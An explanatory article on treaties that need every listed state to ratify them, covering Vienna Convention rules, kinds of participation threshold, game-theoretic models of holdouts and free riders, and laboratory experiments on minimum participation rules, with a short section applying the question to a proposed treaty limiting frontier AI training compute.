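# Holdout States in Agreements That Require Universal Ratification

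## How treaties take effect, and what universal ratification means

A universal ratification rule is a clause that lets an international agreement take effect only when every state on a defined list has ratified it. The list may cover all the members of an organisation, as with changes to the European Union's treaties, or states that the negotiators picked, as with the 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions. Any state on the list can block the agreement by doing nothing. A holdout is a state that withholds assent the others need or strongly want, whether to win a concession or because it objects to the agreement itself.

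Maryland delayed the Articles of Confederation until 1781, and holdouts still keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force. When a state holds out, usually the others accommodate it, the agreement stalls, or the others go ahead without it. Which of these outcomes is possible depends first on treaty law and the agreement's entry-into-force clause.

### From negotiation to entry into force

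The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules. Most of the rules that matter here are defaults, which apply unless the negotiators write something else.

Negotiations end with adoption, when states settle the wording of the treaty. By default, all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption does not bind any state to the substance of the treaty, but under Article 24(4) the provisions on how states give their consent and when the treaty enters into force apply from adoption. Without that rule, a clause on entry into force would have no legal effect until the treaty was in force.

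Signing a treaty is a state's first formal act of support, and it usually does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. But Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. For example, a signatory of a disarmament treaty could debate ratification for years, but building up the weapons that the treaty would abolish would probably breach this obligation.

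States that have already ratified owe the same restraint while they wait for the treaty to enter into force, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention does not specify how many years would count as undue delay. Under a universal ratification rule, a long refusal by one state may in time release the states that ratified promptly from even this modest duty.

By ratifying a treaty, a state consents to be legally bound by it, usually after approval at home, for instance by a parliament. The government then sends a formal instrument to the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty and counts the ratifications. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 500 multilateral treaties, according to the UN handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003).

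Even after some states ratify a treaty, it may bind no one until it enters into force, when it becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Article 24(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiating states set the conditions for entry into force. If they set none, either in the treaty or by separate agreement, Article 24(2) makes universal ratification the default, so the treaty enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound.

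The default rule in Article 24(2) is rarely used, so treaties that require universal ratification today do so because their drafters deliberately included the requirement. The United Nations handbook reports that the default rule has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Its one example of a treaty that required universal ratification is the 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community, which all six signatories had to ratify. The handbook draws almost entirely on treaties deposited with the Secretary-General, and the best-known treaties with universal ratification rules are deposited elsewhere. The Italian government is the depositary for the European Union's treaties, and the United States government is the depositary for NATO's.

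Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without that state's consent. For duties, Article 35 requires the consent in writing. A treaty rule can also come to bind non-parties as customary law, which Article 38 leaves open, but the Convention gives the parties no procedure for making this happen. Even a large majority therefore cannot impose the treaty on a holdout. The willing states can persuade the holdout, offer it something, or proceed and leave it a non-party.

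A state with a narrow objection can in principle also ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state alone. Treaties that require universal ratification tend to rule this out. The test ban treaty allows no reservations to its articles or annexes. Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention requires all parties to accept any reservation if the negotiating states are few and each consented on the understanding that all would apply the whole treaty.

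### Kinds of participation threshold

A participation threshold is the number, share or list of states that must ratify a treaty before it enters into force. The table shows the main kinds.

| Kind of threshold | Real clause | What it requires | Who can block entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), Article 126 | 60 ratifications, from any states | No single state |
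| Count with a weight | Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997), Article 25 | 55 states, including industrialised ("Annex I") states with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Any state or bloc with more than 45% of the group's emissions |
| Named list | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), Article XIV | Ratification by all 44 states in Annex 2 | Each of the 44 |
| All members | Treaty on European Union, Article 48 (ordinary revision) | Ratification of the changes by every member state | Each member |
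| All members | NATO accession protocols | Notice of acceptance from every existing ally | Each ally |
| All members | Articles of Confederation (in force 1781), Article XIII | For any alteration, agreement in Congress and confirmation by every state legislature | Each of the thirteen states |

When a treaty requires only a set number of ratifications, no single state has a veto, whether the number is high or low. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two ratifications, and the 2003 tobacco convention needed forty. The Rome Statute needed sixty, which is a high threshold, but any sixty states could meet it, and the International Criminal Court opened without the United States, Russia or China.

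Weighting ratifications changes this, because some states then count for more than others. Kyoto's clause named no indispensable state, but one could become indispensable once enough others had refused. Russia's ratification became decisive in this way. Weights also require agreed figures. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that damage the ozone layer, required eleven ratifications from states with two-thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986, but did not define "estimated global consumption". According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General announced its entry into force only after the parties had supplied information confirming that the ratifications met the threshold. Kyoto avoided this problem by using the emission figures that states had reported by the date of adoption.

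A universal ratification rule requires ratification either by every state on a named list or by every member. The test ban's negotiators used seemingly neutral criteria for their list, including each state that formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That list is fixed, but under an all-member rule the number of ratifications needed grows with the membership. Six states held vetoes in 1957, and twenty-seven hold them in today's European Union. Similarly, each country that joins NATO adds a government whose acceptance the next applicant will need.

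The clause may also say what happens if the threshold is not met. Under Article XIV of the test ban treaty, the states that have ratified can hold a conference three years after the treaty opened for signature, and again in later years, to consider how to speed up the remaining ratifications, but they cannot waive the requirement that every listed state ratify. Drafters of commodity agreements have given willing states more freedom to proceed, using the device described next.

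### Provisional application

Provisional application means applying a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way.

Provisional application clauses vary considerably in reach. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines lets a state declare, when it ratifies, that it will apply the core prohibition at once. A 1994 agreement revising the deep-seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went much further. If the agreement was not in force by 16 November 1994, when the parent convention took effect, it would apply provisionally from that day to, among others, every state that had consented to its adoption in the General Assembly, unless the state notified the depositary otherwise. Such a state was therefore included if it did nothing,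 whereas an ordinary ratification rule would have left it out.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Convention, wrote of treaties that "enter into force provisionally". The United Nations' *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2013) records that governments at the Vienna conference of 1968–69 changed this to provisional "application". Japan had earlier remarked that the precise legal nature of provisional entry into force did not seem very clear.

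The drafters also considered the case in which a treaty never finally enters into force, which matters most when there is a holdout. Gerald Fitzmaurice, then the Commission's rapporteur on treaties, proposed in 1956 that the provisional obligation should end once the delay became unreasonable or final entry into force was clearly no longer probable. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, suggested in 1962 that any party could leave on six months' notice after an unreasonable delay, but he withdrew the idea when colleagues doubted its wisdom. Article 25(2) includes neither limit. Unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application ends for a state when it notifies the others that it does not intend to become a party.

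So states can apply a treaty provisionally for years while a ratification is missing, but the arrangement is fragile. A state applying a treaty provisionally can normally leave by sending a letter, whereas a party to a treaty in force can generally leave only on the treaty's own terms or under the general rules on withdrawal. Also, if the text has no clause on provisional application, Article 25 requires the agreement of "the negotiating States", which usually include the holdout. The willing states could still make a separate agreement among themselves, but that would mean going ahead without the holdout.

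Commodity agreements can set especially demanding thresholds for entry into force. The 2001 cocoa agreement needed at least five exporting countries with 80% of listed exports and importing countries with 60% of listed imports, so that neither side of the market would be bound without the other. Such thresholds are hard to meet. The United Nations handbook noted in 2003 that five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 had not definitively entered into force. But a high threshold of this sort works as a target, and an agreement can still take effect without meeting it. Under the 2001 text, if the numbers fell short by a set date, the governments that had ratified the agreement or promised to apply it provisionally could meet and put it into force among themselves, which they did in London in June 2003.

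### Three different vetoes

When people say that a state can veto a treaty, they may mean that it can block the adoption of the text, the treaty's entry into force, or later amendments. A state can hold one of these powers without the others.

A state can veto a treaty's adoption when negotiators work by consensus or when the default rule of unanimous consent applies. This veto is often the easiest to get round, because the other states can take the same text to a body that votes. For example, India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, but the UN General Assembly then adopted it by a large majority. India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force, because it was one of the 44 states that had to ratify it.

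That second power comes from the participation threshold alone, and a state can use it by doing nothing. A delegation that blocks consensus has to object openly and give some explanation, whereas a state that withholds ratification can say that its parliament is still considering the matter.

The rules for amending treaties vary more. By default, an amending agreement does not bind a party that stays outside it (Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention), so the other parties may change the rules among themselves and leave the objector under the old text. This protects the objector without giving it a veto, but it creates two regimes under one treaty, which can have absurd results. For example, a 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child raised the membership of its supervisory committee from ten experts to eighteen. On a literal reading, the committee would have had ten members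 for some states and eighteen for others. The parties instead treated the change as binding on everyone.

Negotiators can write a true veto over amendments into a treaty. Any amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards, a proposed change to a regulation fails if even one country applying that regulation objects within three months. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, by contrast, most amendments take effect for all parties if seven-eighths ratify them.

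In the European Union, a major change takes the form of a new treaty that every member must ratify, so the veto over amendment is also a veto over entry into force. The same was true in substance of Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation. Refusing an amendment still has quite different consequences from refusing to ratify the test ban. The existing treaty stays in force, with all its benefits, for every member, whereas refusing a new treaty under a universal rule leaves the other states with whatever law there was before, which may be very little.

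### Which subjects get high thresholds

Almost all international environmental treaties require some minimum level of participation before they take effect, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), an experimental study which adds that little is known about how well these rules promote cooperation. The usual explanation for them is that states are unsure what others will do. Under such a rule, a state can ratify early without the risk of carrying the burden alone. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) classes minimum participation rules as "provision-point mechanisms", a term from the economics of public goods for schemes in which pledges count only once they reach a set total.

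It is harder to explain when negotiators require particular states to ratify, rather than just a set number. In *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) examined 74 multilateral treaties: 21 on the environment, 20 on security, 21 on human rights and 12 on economic matters. She coded a threshold as high if specified states, or states from a specified economic, geographic or other group, had to ratify, and as low if any states could make up the required number. By this measure, the Kyoto Protocol has a high threshold and the International Criminal Court's statute has a low one.

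High thresholds were common in environmental, security and trade treaties. All six trade agreements in the sample had one, and nearly all the security treaties that did were about nuclear weapons or their testing. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had one, although Diallo had expected that field to rank near the top. She attributes the difference to free riders, states that stay out of an agreement but enjoy the benefits its members produce. A country that keeps polluting or testing warheads leaves the countries that stopped worse off. Other governments generally suffer no material harm when a country mistreats its own citizens, so they lose little by letting a human rights treaty take effect without that country, and they may hope that an early start will put pressure on those that haven't joined.

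This is an undergraduate paper with a small sample, and Diallo reports that three of the treaties were judgement calls. The pattern could also arise because drafters copy the clause customary in their field. Diallo rejects this explanation, arguing that copying would produce uniform thresholds within each subject. But twenty of the 21 human rights treaties and all six trade agreements are uniform in this way, so copying may explain part of the result. The environmental and security treaties, where practice is mixed, fit her account better.

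The United Nations handbook, written from the depositary's perspective, similarly finds conditions about specific categories of states in "certain environmental and disarmament treaties". It explains them by the wish to have states with major interests, large contributors and states crucial to implementation take part from the start, and adds that such conditions normally delay entry into force. This evidence does not show that rules requiring universal ratification are common in these fields. A high threshold in Diallo's sense may require only some of the states in a group to ratify, and the named list of 44 is an extreme case of such a threshold.

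### Frontier AI training

Arms control is the usual model for a more recent proposal, a treaty to limit the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. In training, software repeatedly adjusts an AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a very large body of data or succeeds at set tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. For the standard type of language model, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before any later rounds of training.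 The European Union already uses such a figure in its AI Act of 2024, under which general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk. Frontier AI training is training at or near the scale of the most capable models of the day. People who want a treaty to limit it fear that developers will lose control of such systems or hand dangerous abilities to attackers, and they doubt that any government will restrain its own companies while rival countries carry on. They favour limiting compute because training on this scale takes large numbers of specialised chips in big data centres, and inspectors can count the chips. Compute is an imperfect measure, since better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and a limit in FLOP would need revising as methods improve.

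## Holdouts, free riders and the case for requiring every state

When a state limits its AI training, pollution or weapons, it bears the burden of its own restraint, but all states share the benefits. A government may therefore want a treaty to exist but prefer not to join it. Negotiators who require every state to ratify are trying to remove that option. Whether this works depends on what the reluctant states want and what the others would do if one refused.

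### Free riders and holdouts

A free rider enjoys a treaty's benefits without joining, so it gains only if the others go ahead. In *Not It*, McEvoy attributes the temptation to free ride to the fact that most coalitions that form to supply a public good, such as cleaner air, do not need everyone who benefits to join. Under a universal ratification rule, a single refusal keeps the treaty from taking effect, so a state cannot gain the treaty's benefits by staying out.

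The same government can be a free rider under one entry-into-force clause and a holdout under another. Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. If nine ratifications are enough, the tenth can keep dumping waste while its neighbours clean up. If all ten must ratify, its refusal blocks the agreement and the sea stays polluted, so it must have some other reason to refuse.

A state that holds out may be bargaining, delaying because it expects the others to offer better terms even though it prefers the treaty to no treaty, or it may be an objector that prefers no treaty to the one on offer. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett makes a related distinction between free riders and countries that damage the environment but have no interest in protecting it. He argues that trade sanctions against states that stay out of environmental treaties are acceptable only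 when those states are free riders. Sanctions might make the uninterested countries cut their emissions too, but the result would not necessarily be fair. He thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat of sanctions is made fairer by its payments to developing countries, which cover their costs of complying.

In other cases the government wants to ratify, but a parliament, a court or the voters in a referendum block it. Foreign governments may then be negotiating with people who already agree with them. A concession helps only if it changes the minds of those blocking ratification.

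Governments rarely say which of these positions they are in, and a bargaining holdout has good reason to pose as an objector or to blame its parliament, so conduct is a better guide. A bargaining holdout says what it wants in return for ratifying, and ratifies soon after getting it. If it keeps making new demands, it has either learned that delay wins concessions or never wanted the treaty. Objectors tend to turn down concessions on unrelated issues, attack the treaty's central obligation and keep doing what the treaty would ban. A government blocked at home usually submits the treaty to its parliament, argues for it there and keeps to the terms in the meantime.

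A state's reaction when the others prepare to go ahead without it can also help show why it has not ratified. A bargaining holdout has reason to settle because it is about to lose its leverage. A state that quietly welcomes the plan probably hoped to free ride. These signs can mislead, since a government may submit a treaty to parliament knowing that it will lose the vote, and an election can turn an objector into a willing partner.

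### A model of ratification

Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, gives a simple model of how the participation threshold changes a state's choice. Each of N states either emits a pollutant or does not. A state that emits gets a benefit, b, from the factories and consumption that cause the emissions. Every state, including the one responsible, loses 1 for each state that emits.

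If b is greater than 1, a state left to itself will emit, because it gains b and suffers only 1 of the damage. But its emissions do N of damage to all the states together, so if b is smaller than N, they would all be better off if they all stopped. A treaty obliges the states that ratify it to stop emitting once enough have ratified. Kohnz assumes that members comply and leaves out side payments, which are money or concessions on other subjects given to win a state's ratification.

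Take ten states. Nine have b = 8 and ratify, and the table shows what happens when the tenth state ratifies or refuses.

| Tenth state's b | Ratifications needed | Tenth state's choice | Tenth state gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | Ratifies | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | Refuses | 8 − 10 = −2 | −2 |
| 8 | 9 | Refuses | 8 − 1 = 7 | −1 |
| 12 | 10 | Refuses | 12 − 10 = 2 | −2 |
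| 12 | 9 | Refuses | 12 − 1 = 11 | −1 |

When all ten must ratify, a tenth state with b = 8 gets 0 if it ratifies and −2 if it refuses, so it ratifies. The other nine face the same choice, so the treaty takes effect and nobody emits. When nine are enough, the tenth state gains 7 by staying out. The other nine still do better to ratify, because each gets −1 under the treaty and would get −2 if one more state refused and the treaty failed. But each of the ten would prefer to be the one that stays out, and if two try it, the treaty fails.

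A tenth state with b = 12 changes the result. It gets +2 if no agreement takes effect (its breakdown payoff) and 0 under the full treaty, so it is an objector and will use its veto under the universal rule. The other nine then get −2 each. With a threshold of nine, they get −1 each and the objector keeps emitting. In this model, that is also the best outcome for the group, because the objector's benefit of 12 exceeds the total damage of 10 that it causes.

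Kohnz's general results follow the same pattern. In her model, states choose the threshold before they know their own b, and each then learns its own value but not the others'. If every possible value of b lies between 1 and N, the best threshold is 100%. If some states may have b above N, the best threshold is the lowest one at which the remaining states still find it worth ratifying.

The argument for requiring every state therefore has three premises: every state is better off with the full agreement than with none, each state's ratification decides whether the treaty takes effect, and the others would actually abandon the treaty if one state refused. If all three hold, a state that refuses loses the treaty and gains nothing in return.

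### Whether every state gains

The more states a rule covers, the harder it is to be sure that all of them gain. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of preferring the treaty to breakdown, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do is about 74% for the six founders of the European Economic Community, 25% for the twenty-seven members of the European Union today and 10% for the 44 states on the test ban's list. In practice governments influence one another, and negotiators can adjust the text to suit doubtful states before they adopt it, but requiring every state to ratify can still be much riskier with forty states than with six.

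In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that succeed only if a certain fraction of their members take part. Each member knows their own costs but not anyone else's. In very large groups, success becomes either almost certain or almost impossible, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls as the group grows. Under a universal rule, the fraction stays at 100 percent regardless of the group's size.

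Lowering the threshold reduces the risk that an objector will stop the treaty, but it brings back the temptation to free ride. Kohnz gives an example with seven states, each equally likely to have b = 4 or a b so high that it will never ratify. Suppose the threshold is five and a state with b = 4 expects the others with b = 4 to ratify. The probability that at least five of the other six states ratify is 7/64, and in that case its own ratification is unnecessary and leaves it 3 worse off. The probability that exactly four of them ratify is 15/64, and in that case its ratification brings the treaty into force and leaves it 1 better off. The expected loss from ratifying (21/64) exceeds the expected gain (15/64), so the state refuses, and so do the others like it. With a threshold of six, the expected loss falls to 3/64 and the expected gain is 12/64, so the state ratifies.

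Six is therefore the best threshold in this example, provided states do not randomise their decisions. But it is met only if at least six of the seven states have b = 4, and the chance of that is one in sixteen. If all seven had to ratify, the chance would be one in 128. When objectors are this common, no threshold does very well, and the universal rule does worst of those under which any state would ratify.

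An earlier simulation by Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), which Kohnz summarises, also deals with states that are unsure about one another, but it lets their interests vary continuously instead of taking one of two values. The best threshold, as a share of all the states, changed little with the number of states or with the costs, but a great deal with how benefits were distributed among the states. In Kohnz's model the number of states also matters. As it grows, the best threshold rises in absolute terms but falls as a share of the total. Under both models, negotiators need to know how much other governments' interests differ to choose a threshold well, and governments have reasons to hide this.

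A state that prefers the full treaty to a world in which everybody pollutes may still refuse to ratify if it thinks many others would restrain themselves anyway. Kohnz allows for this by giving some states a b below 1, so that they do not emit even without a treaty. Suppose there are ten states, a given state has b = 8, and each of the others has an even chance of being one that never emits. If the treaty fails, that state expects 8 − 1 − 4.5 = 2.5, which is more than the 0 it would get by ratifying. It would ratify only if it expected fewer of the others to hold back. States that show restraint early, or promise it unconditionally, therefore weaken the threat behind the universal rule.

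Governments agree to demanding thresholds even though these may later take away their chance to free ride. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model countries that choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. In equilibrium, a binding threshold sustains a coalition of some of the countries. They argue that this explains why all the countries in a negotiation often accept such a rule even when some do not intend to sign. A country that plans to stay out still benefits if the rule gets the others to join.

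That argument supports high thresholds, but not always universal ones. In the ten-state example, a government certain to be the outsider would vote for a threshold of nine and collect 7. A government with only a one-in-ten chance of being the outsider expects 0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.2 from a threshold of nine and 0 from a threshold of ten, so it should choose the universal rule. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) use the same reasoning in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* to predict that identical players will vote for whichever coalition size gives the group the most. A universal rule is therefore easiest to agree on before governments know who could most easily stay out.

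### Whether each state is pivotal

A pivotal state is one whose ratification decides whether the treaty enters into force. Under a universal rule, every state is pivotal if all the others ratify. If a government expects another state to refuse, its own ratification changes nothing. All ten states could therefore fail to ratify, each correctly expecting the others to do the same, and none could improve its position by ratifying alone.

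Kohnz shows that this difficulty disappears if states ratify one after another and each can see what the earlier ones have done. With b = 8 for everyone, the tenth state will ratify if the first nine have, since 0 is better than −2. The ninth state knows this and ratifies too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier state. Ratifying in sequence has a quite different effect when the threshold is lower. If nine ratifications are enough and everybody knows that every state has b = 8, the first state to act can refuse, which makes the other nine pivotal, so they must carry the burden without it.

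Real ratification looks more like the sequential version, because parliaments vote at different times and in public. But in Kohnz's model each state gets one turn and must use it, and a state with b = 8 has no way to ask for anything. A real government can usually wait for years without formally refusing, and it can still ratify later. The other nine may be unable to tell whether the tenth state is about to ratify or is waiting for an offer. A bargaining holdout is possible only because states can wait in this way.

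### Whether the others would abandon the treaty

The threat to abandon the treaty is the weakest of the three premises. Suppose nine states with b = 8 have ratified and the tenth refuses. Under the universal rule, nothing takes effect and each state gets −2. But the nine could write a new treaty without the tenth and get −1 each, so carrying out the threat leaves each of them worse off by 1. If the tenth state thinks they will notice this, it can refuse and expect a payoff of 7.

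Barrett describes this as a general problem with enforcing treaties. States can easily threaten a huge punishment, but carrying it out usually harms them too, and larger punishments harm them more. Letting a whole treaty collapse because one state refuses to join is about the largest punishment negotiators have.

Barrett applies the same point to the folk theorem in game theory, which says that players who are patient enough and expect to keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome, including full cooperation, because each fears how the others will respond if it cheats. Barrett objects that this assumes the players cannot renegotiate after someone cheats. Governments often do renegotiate. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did so several times in about ten years. When three or more players can renegotiate, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that keeps them all cooperating.

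Kohnz replies to a version of this objection in a footnote. She argues that if one state refused, the rest would not hold together either, because research finds that only very small coalitions are stable. A refusal would therefore lead to almost complete breakdown after all.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on b. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, explain that without any further rule a coalition tends to shrink to the smallest size that is still worthwhile for its members. In Kohnz's model that is b members, rounded up. With ten states and b = 2, only two states would keep restraining themselves, and the state that refused would get 2 − 8 = −6. It would do better to ratify and get 0, so her reply succeeds. With b = 8, the smallest worthwhile coalition has eight members, and the state that refused would get 8 − 2 = 6, so the reply fails.

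The reply also assumes that the remaining states would have no participation threshold the second time. With b = 2, the nine willing states could write a new treaty that all nine of them must ratify. Each would then ratify, because its payoff would be −1 with the treaty and −8 without it, and the tenth state would free ride with a payoff of 1. A universal rule is therefore fully credible only when something stops the willing states from starting again. Negotiating a new treaty may take too long, or they may fear that a second state will demand the same exemption. In some cases, restraint by nine states achieves nothing without the tenth, so they lose nothing by abandoning the treaty.

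Negotiators who want every state to join but cannot credibly threaten the reluctant ones can ask for less. Barrett uses the term "consensus treaty" for an agreement joined by every state with a stake in the matter, and he warns that full participation does not show that free riding has gone away. Every party to such a treaty provides too little of the public good, because a more demanding text would need punishments that nobody would carry out. He thinks countries may still be right to choose this "broad but shallow" treaty over a "narrow but deep" one when wide participation lowers the total cost, as it does for climate change, where having more members gives more places to cut emissions cheaply.

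Weaker terms do not win over every objector. Suppose the ten-state treaty required each state to cut its emissions by only half, which also halved the costs and benefits. The state with b = 12 would get 6 − 5 = 1, still less than the 2 it gets from breakdown. A shallower treaty helps only if the first cuts are much cheaper than later ones, or if the objector has to cut less than the others.

### Laboratory experiments

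Experiments can show whether people respond to thresholds as the models predict, although they cannot reproduce a parliament or a foreign ministry. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund recruited 72 people, put them in groups of six and kept each group together for 20 rounds. In each round the members first voted on how many of them had to join an agreement before it took effect. For 60 seconds they could see one another's votes and change their own, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. Each person then had 60 seconds to decide whether to join, and could watch the others' decisions. If enough people joined, each person who had joined paid 10 into a common project; otherwise nobody paid.

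In half the groups, every contribution was worth an average of 4.5 to each of the six players. When all players had the same returns, each earned 10 if no agreement formed and 27 if all six joined. Total earnings were highest when all six joined, but a player could earn more by staying out of an agreement of five, which paid the outsider 32.5 and each member 22.5. In the other groups, only the first three contributions produced any benefit, so total earnings were highest with exactly three members, who earned 13.5 each while the three outsiders earned 23.5 each. In half the sessions, the researchers gave some players higher returns than others, but this made little difference to the results.

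| | All six needed for the best result | Three needed for the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agreement of any size formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Rounds in which the best size formed | 68.3% | 23.3% |
| Success rate once the group had adopted the best threshold | 95.4% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When the best result required all six subjects to take part, they generally voted for the universal rule and then kept to it. The full agreement almost always formed under that rule. McEvoy and colleagues compare their subjects' 87.5% of possible earnings with 60.5%, 22% and 57.9% in three earlier experiments, which had similar incentives but no minimum membership.

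The three-member rule failed 31 of the 59 times that groups adopted it, even though it would have left every member better off than no agreement. In 29 of those failures, someone who had voted for a threshold of three or more refused to join when the agreement could not form without them. Eighteen of these refusals came from people who had voted for the three-member rule. Groups also adopted the six-member rule in about a quarter of the rounds, although three of the six contributions were then wasted.

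McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal earnings. Joining a three-member agreement raised a player's earnings by 3.5, but left that player earning 10 less than each of the three outsiders, and 6 less than the other five players on average. A player who would give up more than about 0.58 units of earnings to narrow that average gap by one unit will prefer no agreement. That player might still vote for the three-member rule in the hope of being one of the outsiders.

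Because the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, a player could instead have blocked an agreement in order to teach the others to take their turn at paying. Governments may have either motive. In both cases, a refusal that looks irrational judged by one round's earnings need not be a mistake, and requiring everyone to join removes the grievance about outsiders.

In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) tested whether a weaker threshold would at least produce more agreements. Groups of four could form an institution whose members had to contribute all their money to a common project. One version required all four to join, another required at least three, and the last let the group try for four first and fall back on three if that failed. If all four joined, each player ended up with 1.6 times the starting amount. If only three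 joined, each member ended up with 1.2 times the starting amount and the outsider with 2.2 times.

Lowering the threshold did not increase the number of institutions formed, and groups earned most in the two versions where unanimity was either the only rule or the first one they tried. This supports starting with a demand for universal participation, even if negotiators have a fallback in mind. But quite a few groups settled for an institution of three and tolerated the outsider. Gerber and colleagues take this as evidence that strong aversion to inequality is not very common, which is hard to reconcile with McEvoy and colleagues' explanation.

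Everyone in both experiments gained from full participation, so there was no objector to veto the agreement under a universal rule. When too few people joined, the software also prevented the others from renegotiating and carrying on without them, except in the one version where Gerber and colleagues had built in a fallback. The experiments therefore confirm that universality works when all three premises hold, but they cannot show how often the premises hold in diplomacy. The samples were also small, with only six groups producing the 120 rounds behind each column of the table above. Gerber and colleagues note that their players were identical, their groups small and their institution's enforcement perfect.

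McEvoy and Stranlund later examined more closely why people block an agreement. They used groups of ten, reshuffled them after every round, and varied both the threshold and the gap between what outsiders and members earned. They ran each combination for 52 group rounds.

| Members needed, out of ten | Outsiders' advantage | Agreements formed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 96.2% |
| 6 | 7 | 86.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 75.0% |
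| 6 | 15 | 61.5% |

For a given threshold, people blocked more agreements when outsiders gained more. McEvoy and Stranlund had also expected agreements to form more often with a higher threshold, because there would be fewer free riders to resent. Instead, agreements formed somewhat less often with six required members than with three, although the difference was mostly not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that larger coalitions are harder to coordinate.

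The researchers took the results for three members with the smaller gap, and for six members with the larger gap, from earlier sessions at the University of Massachusetts. They ran the other two combinations at Appalachian State University. Comparisons that change only the threshold or only the gap therefore also compare students at two universities, which weakens them.

McEvoy and Stranlund cite older experiments with similar results. Van de Kragt and colleagues (1983) and Dawes and colleagues (1986) had groups of seven decide whether to contribute $5 each to a shared good, and the groups succeeded less often when they needed five contributors than when they needed three. But a rule of five out of seven, or six out of ten, requires more people to pay than a lower threshold would, while still letting others free ride. Only a rule that includes everyone prevents free riding completely, so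 these results do not contradict the high success rates under unanimity. They suggest that raising a threshold partway, for example from half the states to three-quarters, may make agreement harder without providing the main advantage of requiring every state.

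## Where a holdout's bargaining power comes from

The players in these experiments could only join or refuse. When a treaty needs every state to ratify, each government can also demand concessions in return for joining. How much it gets depends on how well it would do without the treaty, how long it can wait, whether the others have already ratified, and whether it can show that it is unable to accept less.

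### Why unanimity protects members and slows decisions

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask why anyone would choose a voting rule that doesn't require everyone's consent. They distinguish external costs, the harm members suffer when others take decisions against their interests, from the time and effort a group spends reaching agreement. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they argue that external costs fall to zero when everyone must agree, because no member will willingly accept harm that he can block. They add in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always support unanimous consent if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort.

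Reaching agreement takes time and effort even when everybody stands to gain. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that each member wants as much of the gain as possible and therefore hides how much he wants the deal. Haggling doesn't increase the total gain. When two people bargain, the one who refuses gives up his own gain and shares the blame for the failure. In a larger group, each member bears less of the responsibility and is less sure what the rest will accept, so each concedes more reluctantly. Buchanan and Tullock expect the time and effort needed for a decision to rise with the number who must agree, probably at an increasing rate.

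Town planning in some places uses a rule just short of unanimity, under which the owners of 20% of the neighbouring property can block a change in how a plot is used. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn one could hold out for the whole surplus from the change. If four-fifths are enough, an owner who turns down compensation may find too few allies to block the change and end up with nothing. A threshold slightly below 100% can therefore greatly weaken a holdout, because the others can replace its consent with someone else's.

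Buchanan and Tullock expect harder bargaining in groups whose members differ sharply, since people who know little about what the others want are slower to concede. Yet members of such groups, including rival powers negotiating a treaty, are also the most likely to insist on a veto, because they have the most to fear from being outvoted.

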